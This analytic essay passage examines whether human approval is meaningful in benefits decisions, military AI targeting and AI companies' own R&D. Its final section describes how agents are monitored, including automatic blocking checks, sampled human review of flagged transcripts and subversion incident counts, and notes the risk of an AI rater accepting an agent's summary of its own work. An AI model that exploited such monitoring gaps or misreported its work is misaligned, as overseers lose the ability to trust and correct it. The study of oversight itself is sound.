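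A regulator could use three kinds of office records to judge whether caseworkers review the system's output. Override rates show how often they reject it, time per case shows whether they could have read the file, and access logs show whether they opened the raw data or only the summary. None of these is conclusive alone. A low override rate may mean that the system is accurate, and an experienced caseworker may settle a simple claim in two minutes. An office could also distort the records by setting a quota of overrides or keeping each claim on the screen for a minimum time. But a caseworker who never overrules the system, spends 30 seconds on each claim and never opens a file probably isn't reviewing the claims.

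Auditing a sample of cases can show whether a reviewer accepts every flag because the system is accurate or because she is careless. Suppose the caseworker signs refusals for all 100 flagged claims, and 10 of them should have been approved. An auditor who rereads 30 of the 100 at random, with the full records, has about a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one wrong refusal. At ten minutes a claim, this takes five hours. The human share cannot show the difference, because it is zero whenever she follows every flag.

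Records like these describe a pattern, but a claimant usually challenges one refusal. The caseworker may have signed 89 claims without reading them and studied the ninetieth for an hour. The CJEU accepted evidence of a pattern in SCHUFA, where the issue was how banks generally responded to low scores. The UK test concerns involvement in the particular decision, so an office could defend that one refusal even if its general practice is poor.

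Much then depends on who has the burden of proof. The claimant cannot see the office's logs, just as OQ could not see how the bank used her score. The Bayreuth court's approach would help the claimant, because it presumed reliance and left the agency to disprove it. If regulators or other courts also presumed that a reviewer had followed the system's score, an office that wanted credit for its caseworker's judgement would have a reason to keep good records. Without that presumption, an office that keeps no logs might be harder to challenge than one that does.

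The AI Act avoids most of this argument because a signature has almost no effect on how a system is classified. The drawback is that the system is classified as high-risk whether the office using it has a careful caseworker or approves every flag. That difference matters only later, when authorities check whether the human oversight that the Act requires of high-risk systems works, and they will need much the same records to do so.

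## What does the four-stage model show about military targeting?

Military targeting raises the same question as the signed refusals in the benefits office, but with lives at stake. Software finds, ranks and describes possible targets, and an officer approves a strike. US commanders say that people make the final decision, and the Israeli army says that its analysts verify each target. The four-stage model helps show which part of this process critics dispute. Most rules on autonomous weapons concern selecting a target and attacking it, while the AI systems now in use do much of their work before any officer decides.

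### A targeting chain by stage

Military planners call the sequence from finding a target to striking it the kill chain. A well-documented current example is the US chain built around the Maven Smart System. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) describes Maven as a government-owned platform, developed by the software company Palantir, that combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and maps. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026), users can also identify targets, compare possible responses and track the results in Maven.

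| Work in the chain | Stage | Who or what does it |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering images and reports | Information acquisition | Satellites, drones, intelligence staff |
| Combining them and classifying each site | Information analysis | Maven, intelligence analysts |
| Proposing and ranking targets, comparing ways to strike | Decision selection | Maven, military planners |
| Approving a target | Decision selection | Commander |
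| Striking it | Action implementation | Ship, aircraft or ground unit, and the guided weapon |

Proposing a target and approving it both belong to the decision selection stage. A system that shortlists targets is at level 3 on the ten-level scale, and one that recommends a single target is at level 4. If the second system also launched the strike once the commander approved it, it would be at level 5.

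The commander has one advantage over the benefits caseworker, who never sees the false claims that the scoring system misses. Sites that the targeting software misses are not attacked, and a person still has to approve the target if the software wrongly lists a school as a barracks. Whether that person can recognise the school depends on the information that comes with the nomination.

### What the rules count as autonomy

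The main US policy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), defines a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further action by an operator. This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator can select a particular formation of enemy tanks, for example, but sending a weapon to attack any tank of a certain model does not count as selecting a target.

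The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons falls roughly between levels 5 and 6 on the ten-level scale. A semi-autonomous weapon waits for approval, and an autonomous one fires unless somebody stops it. Douer and Meyer calculated the same human share for both types when the operator has enough time, so the legal category alone is a poor guide to a person's influence.

Whether a weapon is classed as autonomous or semi-autonomous affects how much review it needs. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this in urgent cases. Some defensive weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that intercept objects, not people, to protect bases and ships from sudden attack. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this review.

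A semi-autonomous weapon can acquire, track and identify potential targets, cue them to the operator, rank the selected targets, choose when to fire and guide the munition. The acquisition and analysis stages can be fully automatic, along with most of the action stage, provided that a person keeps control over selecting the target.

Software that only gathers, analyses or nominates can therefore be exempt from the senior review in two ways. The directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, which probably exempts Maven because it manages information and does not itself release weapons. If the Pentagon did treat Maven as part of a weapon, its work would still match the directive's list of semi-autonomous functions, which do not need the review. The department's 2020 AI principles, which the directive repeats, still apply to its AI capabilities in general and call for auditable data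 sources, and the law of war still binds whoever orders an attack.

The International Committee of the Red Cross similarly defines an autonomous weapon by its autonomy in the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. A system that lists targets but leaves the attack to people is therefore not an autonomous weapon under this definition either.

These definitions predate the software. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), the 2023 directive kept the 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon almost word for word, dropping only "human" before "operator". This changes little, since the glossary defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system. But that entry is based on the same assumption as the original four-stage model, that one person is in charge of one machine. A ship's crew that launches a cruise missile operates the weapon, but it may receive the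 target's coordinates from distant staff, who took them from a database that someone else maintains. The directive also requires commanders to exercise judgement, but it doesn't specify how much of this chain they have to examine.

### The Israeli systems that +972 Magazine described

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described a targeting chain in which, according to his sources, the approval step had become almost a formality. *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024) draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, whom +972 Magazine (2024) identified only by initials. They described a system, also called Lavender, that looked for suspected militants in Gaza.

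According to Fortune (2024), Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics they matched. People with high scores became potential targets, as many as 37,000 at one point. The underlying data reportedly included some civil defence workers, which could have raised the scores of people whose lives or work resembled those of rescuers.

Lavender was one of several systems. The Conversation reports that another, Habsora ("the Gospel"), identified buildings to bomb, and that a third, "Where's Daddy?", alerted the military when a person on Lavender's list came home. Lavender analyzed information and nominated people, Habsora nominated places, and "Where's Daddy?" acquired information that determined when to strike. The timing of a strike greatly affected others in the house, who were not on any list.

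According to the passage from Abraham's article reproduced by Longreads (2024), officers had sweeping permission early in the war to adopt the lists without checking why the machine had chosen someone or examining the raw intelligence. One source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" in approving targets, and that he normally spent about 20 seconds on each one, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

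At 20 seconds each, checking 37,000 people would take one person about 206 hours, or five weeks of work. According to the sources, the army knew that Lavender was about 90 per cent accurate. If that means a tenth of the people listed were not militants, the list contained about 3,700 mistakes. A check that the target was male would have caught only the women and girls listed by mistake. The figure could mean something else, such as 90 per cent agreement with a test sample chosen by the army, and there could then be more or fewer mistakes.

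The total also depends on the score above which a person became a target. Whoever set that threshold decided how many thousands of people the officers would consider. The manager in the benefits office makes a similar decision, but a claimant, unlike a target, can appeal.

### What the army denies, and what others have established

The Israeli army rejected the account. In a statement quoted in IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*, it said that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" and described its software as information management tools that help analysts gather and analyse intelligence from different sources. According to the AI Incident Database, the army also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It said its rules required analysts to "conduct independent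 examinations" to verify a target. Months earlier, it had acknowledged using automatic tools to produce targets quickly.

The dispute is partly about which stage the tools belong to. The army places them at acquisition and analysis, while Abraham's sources describe them as selecting whom to kill. A system that scores people for resemblance to militants could fit either description, depending on what officers do with the score. The dispute is also about practice. Analysts may have been required to verify each target independently even if officers under pressure spent 20 seconds on each, so the rule and the officers' account could both be true.

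Fortune could not verify the unnamed officers' claims. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* offers the best independent evidence of the army's digital tools. In May 2024 the organisation found operational data that the army had apparently posted by mistake in the source code of its evacuation website. The data concerned systems for monitoring people's movements in Gaza and for projecting how many civilians an attack in a given area would harm. It showed that the army used population data in planning attacks, but did not confirm Lavender's list, its accuracy or the time spent on each approval.

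The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), by the US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, treats Israel's use of Gospel and Lavender as established fact. It links to a separate case study for this and adds no evidence about how people reviewed the results.

### Maven and the war with Iran

US officials have been much more open about how much they use AI. The Pentagon raised the ceiling of Maven's contract above $1 billion in 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the number of users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 by September. Much of this growth followed Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Officials cited by Terrill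 put the count at over 2,000 in the first 96 hours and said that Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day.

Language models are now part of the targeting process. According to the Washington Institute, Claude, a model made by Anthropic, provided "an additional reasoning layer" inside Maven. That phrase is too vague to show which stage Claude was used for. Summarising reports about a site is analysis, while making a case for attacking it before another site is part of the decision. The distinction matters because, in the experiments on language models described earlier, a persuasive explanation made people more likely to accept a wrong answer.

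In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, said that AI systems sift huge amounts of data in seconds so that leaders can decide faster, and that humans make the final decisions (Infobae, *EEUU confirma el uso de herramientas de Inteligencia Artificial en su ofensiva*, 2026). In the fuller version of his remarks on natoaktual.cz, he said that people would always decide what to shoot, what not to shoot and when, and that AI could cut work that took hours or days to seconds.

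Some of that speed has little to do with choosing targets. Brennan cites the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, who credited AI with cutting the time to get threat intelligence to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. This supports automating acquisition heavily, because the crew learns of the danger sooner and still decides how to respond.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The Pentagon investigated but had not published its findings by late October, so the details come from officials who spoke to Bloomberg. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the strike killed 123 children. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 deaths in all and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

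The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026), satellite images had shown changes at the site for almost a decade, including walls, separate entrances and a playground. An intelligence analyst reportedly noticed some of them as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database still wrongly listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

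In the model's terms, the sensors acquired the right information and a person drew at least part of the right inference. The failure came at a handoff, when a correct analysis did not reach the agents who used the database, so everyone after that point could reason carefully and still choose a school as a target.

Accounts of Maven's role in the Minab strike differ. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on the software and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

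If both accounts are accurate, no person or system was responsible for the critical task of checking the age of the data. The staff thought the software did it, and the vendor had never agreed that it would. After the strike, Palantir built tools that re-examine the intelligence on a target and flag inconsistencies a human reviewer might have missed. These tools give the task to a machine, but someone still has to act on the warnings, and staff may come to treat the absence of a warning as proof that a site is safe to attack.

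AI was not the only cause. The officials also blamed an order for an overwhelming opening assault, which shortened the time for finalising targets, and cuts to the staff who work to protect civilians. A targeting staff without AI could have chosen the same site from the same database. As the New Indian Express notes, the available reporting does not show that an AI system decided on its own to attack a school.

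### Does an officer's approval keep the decision human?

Those who think people still make the decision can point out that an officer can refuse any nominated target, knows the commander's aims and answers in law for the attack, none of which is true of the software. They can also argue that commanders never read all the raw intelligence. Before Maven, a staff officer summarised it for them, and few people would have said that the staff officer made the decision. If software now does the sorting in seconds, people have more time for judgement. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision on Minab.

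Critics reply that this authority means little if the officer cannot use it. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a US congressional human rights commission in September that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She doubted that a person supervising several AI systems can recognise a wrong recommendation in time, and cited Ukraine, where AI has cut some decisions from hours to minutes. Douer and Meyer argue more generally that a person who gets all their information through the machine and acts on its advice contributes little to the outcome. They therefore consider broad policies of keeping a human in the loop misleading.

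On this view, the decision is now made earlier, by the people who maintain the database, set the threshold or order so many strikes in a day that nobody can study each one. Humans still decide, so the disagreement is partly about which humans, and whether any of them considers the particular target.

The comparison with a staff officer partly answers the complaint about raw data. A commander can ask a staff officer how old a photograph is or how sure the officer is, and officers who have worked on a target for days may remember a doubt they left out of the summary. Software can offer the same access if it shows its sources and their dates. The unpublished inquiry would help to show whether Maven's users had that access at Minab and the time to use it.

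The pace of strikes also doesn't show how closely people reviewed each target. A thousand targets in 24 hours, roughly the rate on the first day in Iran, is one every 86 seconds. But if 100 officers shared the approvals and each worked for 12 hours, they would have 72 minutes per target. With 10 officers, it would be about seven minutes. Planners may also have studied many of the targets for months before the war, leaving only a quick final approval. In that case the risk is different, because a file that was accurate when studied may be out of date by the time of the strike.

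### Evidence that would separate the two positions

Rejection rates and time per case, which a regulator would want from a benefits office, would also help in assessing military targeting, but they are needed for every step in the targeting chain. An officer who rejects one nomination in a thousand may be approving nominations without judging them, or may be reviewing a list from which analysts have already removed a third. If approval is a real decision, somebody in the chain should reject wrong nominations at a much higher rate than right ones.

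Published recall figures from the Swedish mammography trial show that radiologists often disagreed with the program on cases in the highest-risk group. No comparable figure for Lavender or Maven appears to be public. US officials have released numbers of targets, users and pages, which measure how much Maven does, not how people check it. The 20-second and 90 per cent figures for Lavender come from unnamed officers whose account the army disputes.

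Independent sources are the most important item for Minab, where a recent image would have shown a playground. For each target, a military could record the date of the newest image, whether an analyst looked at it, and whether anyone consulted a source outside the targeting database. Publishing these records for individual targets could reveal secrets, but an overall figure, such as the share of approved targets with an image less than a month old, would reveal much less.

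Trainers could also test the approval step without wartime data. During an exercise, they could add sites they know to be schools or clinics to the list of nominations, with out-of-date records like those for Minab, and count how many the officers approve. Repeating the exercise at different speeds, with and without access to the raw images, would show how much speed and access affect the number of wrong approvals. The results would not prove what happened in Gaza or Iran, but they would show whether officers working at that pace can catch the kind of error the approval step is meant to stop.

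## How do AI companies rate the automation of their own work?

AI companies use their own systems to help build new ones, and some now publish figures on how much of that work the systems do. These companies usually assign one level to a whole task or one label to a whole system, which makes change over time easy to follow. But readers can seldom tell from the figures who chose a research problem, who read the results, who approved them and who put the finished work into use.

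### Epoch AI's list of tasks

Forecasters want to know how much AI research and development (AI R&D) is already done by AI systems, because a system that could do all of it would greatly speed up its own improvement. They usually rely on easier measures, such as computing power or the length of task a model can complete. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, took a more direct approach in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). It divided the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current systems automate each one.

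The idea comes from O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 jobs in the US economy by their tasks and skills. Economists use it to study automation, but its tasks are too broad for rating automation within AI companies. The job closest to AI researcher includes the task "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which covers nearly everything an AI engineer does.

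Epoch's tasks fall into six categories that follow the research cycle, each with its own inputs and outputs. For example, work in the "Run" category might start with a finished benchmark (a standard test for AI systems) and the software it needs, and end with a set of results. Its three subcategories are monitoring runs, keeping large groups of computers working, and keeping the service for users stable.

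Each task gets a rating from 0 to 5.

| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful | Everything |
| 1 | Helps now and then, for example by looking things up or polishing text | The work, much as before |
| 2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive the work and review all of it |
| 3 | Does large parts of the task | Direct it closely, make the decisions and join the parts together |
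| 4 | Completes most of the task from a general request | Supervise, correct and approve |
| 5 | Completes the task from end to end | Little or nothing |

If a researcher writes a paper and asks a chatbot to tidy the wording, the task is at level 1. If she asks an agent to build a tool for plotting results, and only corrects and approves its work, the task is at level 4.

Epoch's researchers compiled the list of tasks from published work and brainstorming, and they describe the ratings as quite subjective. They split a task in two if AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. They also divided tasks more finely if the work depends on "taste", such as deciding whether to use a training method on a larger scale, because people disagree about how well AI can do this. The four-stage model divides work for a similar reason, since a machine may be ready to analyse a problem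 long before people let it choose the solution. But Epoch splits tasks case by case, so some tasks on its list still combine several stages.

### How Anthropic used the scale

Anthropic applied the scale to its own work in September 2026. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much of the company's AI R&D is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic calls the first measurement the R&D Automation Index and labels the scale's levels AL0 to AL5.

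According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic built the index from internal records of its work, including Slack messages. By August, AI was leading 26 per cent of the AI R&D work (AL4), up from less than 1 per cent in February. None of the work was at AL5 and more than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, so at least 64 per cent was at AL3, where people still make the decisions.

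That last result depends on a demanding definition. Epoch's level 5 allows "little or no" human involvement in a task. In Mint's account, a system at AL5 would identify a problem, decide how to address it, and develop, test and deploy a solution without a person. An agent that fixes a small bug unattended could reach level 5 under Epoch's wording but not under Mint's description, which covers a whole pipeline.

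Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-produced work and the lack of a standard method. An AI rater might miss the same things as the agents whose work it rates, or accept an agent's summary of its work without checking it.

The February figure suggests that the rater rarely mistook lower-level work for AL4. If it had done so for even 3 per cent of that work, the figure would have been well above 1 per cent. Errors in borderline cases are harder to rule out. At least 64 per cent of the work was at AL3 in August, and a slightly more generous rater that moved a tenth of that work up to AL4 would have raised the index from 26 to about 32 per cent. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data so that they can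 monitor measurements like this one, and they could also rate a sample of the same tasks.

A percentage of "work" also depends on how the tasks are weighted, which neither Mint nor Business Today explains. Suppose AI leads nine repairs that would each take a person an hour, while a researcher leads one project that takes 27 hours. AI leads 90 per cent of the work if every task counts equally, but 25 per cent if tasks are weighted by hours.

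Even with fixed weights, the total can change when AI adds new work. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that measuring the "fraction of work done by AIs" ignores how AI changes what work a company does. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* reports that in an earlier staff survey, 27 per cent of the work employees did with Claude was on tasks that nobody would otherwise have done, such as making optional tools or exploring ideas not worth pursuing by hand. Suppose a team does 100 tasks a month, none led by AI, and then has agents take on 35 extra ones. AI now leads 35 of 135 tasks, or 26 per cent, although people have handed over none of their old work.

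### One research task, rated both ways

Epoch's subcategory for monitoring runs covers watching training and tests in progress, catching problems as they emerge, and getting a run back on track. In a training run, a model learns from data over days or weeks, and a fault can waste a lot of expensive computing. The description includes all four stages. Watching is acquisition, catching a problem is analysis, and getting the run back on track means choosing a remedy and applying it.

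Suppose a model's error rate jumps overnight during training. An agent monitoring the run concludes that a faulty machine is the cause and that the run should restart from the last saved copy of the model. Depending on the arrangement, the agent either proposes the restart and waits for an engineer to approve it, or restarts the run at once and tells the engineer afterwards.

| Rating | Agent waits for approval | Agent restarts, then reports |
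|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | High | High |
| Information analysis | High | High |
| Decision selection | Level 5 | Level 7 |
| Action implementation | High | High |
| Epoch's scale | 4 | 4 |

Both arrangements fit Epoch's level 4, because the agent does most of the task and the engineer supervises and corrects it. But if the diagnosis is wrong, an engineer who spots the mistake can prevent the restart only under the first arrangement. Under the second, the restart has already discarded everything the model learned since the last saved copy.

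Neither rating shows what happened before the agent started work or after it finished. A research lead may have decided weeks earlier to train this model, and someone else may have set the rule on which restarts the agent can do alone. A second agent might later summarise the run for a meeting on whether to release the model. The general request at level 4 could also come from another agent, so a task could count as human-supervised although no person chose it. An assessor would need a table like the one for the benefits office to trace these steps.

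That table would also show how often each arrangement applies. If the agent restarts 180 of 200 faulty runs alone and refers the other 20 to a person, a single level for the task doesn't show that split. Anthropic's index captures such splits better than Epoch's list, because it rates pieces of work from the company's records and reports the share at each level. But it still gives each piece only one level.

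### An intern, five roles and a set of metrics

Benchmarks are the most familiar way to measure AI's research ability, but they settle most of these questions in advance. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the benchmark fifteen months later. The published paper supplies the problem and the method, so a high score doesn't show who would choose them in a company.

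In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction, while people still set the research priorities. This definition specifies who chooses the problem more clearly than AL4 does, at least for the company's overall direction. But it doesn't specify who makes the smaller decisions during several days of work, such as which results to follow up.

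*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) classifies agents by the role left to the user. An operator directs the work, and the agent helps when asked. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent. A consultant gives advice while the agent leads. The agent asks an approver for approval only in certain situations, such as before a risky action. An observer watches and can stop the agent in an emergency.

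These roles describe decisions and actions better than a task level does. The engineer is an approver in the first arrangement for the training run and closer to an observer in the second. However, the roles are defined for a single user, as the original four-stage model was for a single operator. The research lead who chose the model, the engineer on duty and the manager who decides whether to release it may each have a different role towards the same agent. An approver's role also mixes two levels of decision automation, because the agent asks for approval of some actions and carries out the rest on its own.

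Researchers mostly affiliated with GovAI, an AI governance institute, propose a broader set of 14 metrics in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026). The metrics cover the extent of automation and its effects on AI progress and human oversight. The paper defines oversight as understanding the R&D process and exercising informed control over it, and the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow the gap by freeing researchers to check more, or widen it by producing more code and experiments than they can review.

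Several of the metrics relate directly to how work is divided. Companies would record how they use AI in high-stakes decisions, how researchers divide their time and what AI systems have permission to do. Chan and colleagues consider these three the most feasible starting points for tracking oversight. Counting AI subversion incidents takes more effort, and assessing in retrospect how well oversight worked takes still more. Chan and colleagues expect no single metric to be enough. If a company used AI in more high-stakes decisions and also found more defects in AI-produced work, the two changes together could be a serious concern even if neither looked alarming alone.

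The table sets these measures against the four questions from the start of this section.

| Measure | Who chose the problem? | Who read the results? | Who approved them? | Who deployed the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's level 4 | Whoever made the request, perhaps an agent | Unclear | A person, at some point | Unclear |
| OpenAI's research intern | People, for overall priorities | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
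| User as approver | Unclear | Unclear | The user, for actions the agent refers | Unclear |
| Metrics of Chan and colleagues | Partly, from AI use in high-stakes decisions | Partly, from how researchers spend their time | Partly, from AI use in high-stakes decisions | Partly, from lists of permissions |

Chan and colleagues' metrics come closest to covering every column, but they describe a company as a whole. They could show, for example, that researchers spend a tenth of their time on reviews, but not whether anyone reviewed a particular result.

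Their list also includes the distribution of computing power, which Anthropic has started to publish. In a sample week in July 2026, about 6 per cent of its computing power for AI R&D went to safety work. For R&D driven by AI, the share was about 12 per cent. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative and notes that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing. The figures show what the company worked on, but not whether people or agents made the decisions behind that work.

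### How much of the work people check

Work counts as AL4 only if a person supervises it, so the rating is more reassuring if people have time to supervise. Evidence from Anthropic suggests that they have little time to do so. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, AI agents directed by employees were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. In response, employees have started building tools that make agents' work easier to follow and monitoring that work at a higher level.

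The ratio is higher in research. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* gives 19 agent hours for each human hour in Anthropic's research organisations. At that rate, a researcher with a 40-hour week would have about 760 agent hours to supervise. If she spent ten hours reviewing, she would have 47 seconds for each agent hour. Much of that work, such as a long test that either passes or fails, may not need close reading. But she could not read all of it, so a person or a system has to decide which parts she sees.

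Code review is one step under the same pressure. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude produced more code, human review became the constraint on the company's work. Anthropic calls this a textbook example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the time taken by the other parts of a process limits the gain from speeding up one part. If writing code takes 60 per cent of a project's time and review takes the rest, even instant writing makes the project only 2.5 times faster (1 ÷ 0.4). The share of code that Claude writes therefore mostly measures the action stage, and it can rise a great deal while the people who approve the code do as much work as before, or more.

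In Anthropic's staff survey, most employees said they could "fully delegate" between 0 and 20 per cent of their work to Claude, meaning they could hand it over without needing to check it. This is closer to AL5 than to AL4, so the survey does not contradict the index. Engineers tended to delegate work that was easy to verify, low in stakes or boring. If they still do, a rise in AI-led work would mostly affect tasks where an unnoticed error does little harm. This cannot be confirmed from the index alone, because it does not record the stakes of each task.

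Anthropic has also published figures on how often its oversight systems intervene. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on its most-used internal platform. They made more than a billion decisions that month, and an automatic check blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in all. These figures count only refusals by software, not requests that employees turned down. The rate could be low because the check is lenient or because the agents seldom try anything they should not.

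Very few cases reach a person through this route. According to Mint, a separate check after the event flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and human reviewers see about 50 of the highest-priority cases, or one in 2,000 of those flagged. Business Today reports that one or two in every thousand transcripts are flagged, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million, so people see roughly one in every one to two million this way.

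Nobody could read 50 million transcripts, so sending people only a small number is not in itself a fault. But the figure of 50 doesn't show how many cases deserve a person's attention, since it would be the same if the true number were ten a week or five hundred. To estimate that number, the company would need to have people read a random sample of the transcripts that never reached them. Besides these 50 cases, employees see some of their own agents' work during the day.

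The division of work also affects who will be able to check it later. Financial Express reports that junior employees fell from 27 to 9 per cent of Anthropic's technical hires, and Wilmers and colleagues found that hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgement than on technical knowledge and implementation. Both changes suit a workplace where agents write the code and people decide what to build. But Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who stop doing hands-on work may lose the detailed understanding they need to find errors. Parasuraman and colleagues included this kind of skill loss among their criteria, although here some future reviewers might never acquire the skills at all.

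### The case for one level per task

A task-level scale takes much less work than a full account of who did what. Rating sixty tasks takes sixty judgements, while rating each one at all four stages would take 240, and recording who had authority at every step would take many more. The scale's wording is also easy for outsiders to follow, since most readers can understand that AI "leads" a task under supervision without learning about the four stages.

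Companies can also apply the scale to past work. Epoch published it in June 2026, so Anthropic must have rated February's work afterwards, from records. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic's chart goes back to August 2025 and that the company believes other AI companies could reproduce the index. If the same model rates every month with the same instructions, a steady bias affects each month alike, and the trend may still be right. However, agents tend to leave more written records than people do, so a month with more agents may look more automated partly because its AI work is better documented.

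A single percentage is also easier to publish than the details behind it. In November, Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, released an outside assessment of Anthropic's pace of development. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR interviewed employees and analysed internal data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and guessed that AI itself was much of the reason. Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could explain its estimates. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder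 to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

METR's limit to well-specified tasks also affects how to read the index, because someone has to turn a vague aim into such a task. McCandlish noted METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. A company could therefore move quickly from AL3 to AL4 on tasks that people have already defined, while the work of defining them changes much more slowly.

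Levels also don't measure quality. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six recent models on real tasks from its own work, according to its *Our latest work*. None met the standard it sets for employees, including the two that lead its index of general capabilities. A task at AL4 might therefore result in excellent work or a draft that a supervisor has to spend a long time fixing.

Epoch's researchers intend their list as one signal among several and expect it to need revision. Some tasks may disappear instead of becoming automated. For example, people write memos to tell each other what an experiment found, and AI systems may share this information in another way. AI might even improve by methods that look nothing like current research, which a list based on human work would miss.

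The cost argument is weaker when a model does the rating. If the model is already reading the records for a task, it adds little expense to ask who made the request, who saw the raw results, who approved the outcome and who deployed it. People would still have to check a sample of the answers, and some records would not contain the answers. Anthropic could start with the 26 per cent of work at AL4, where its claim that people remain in charge depends most on what the supervisor did.
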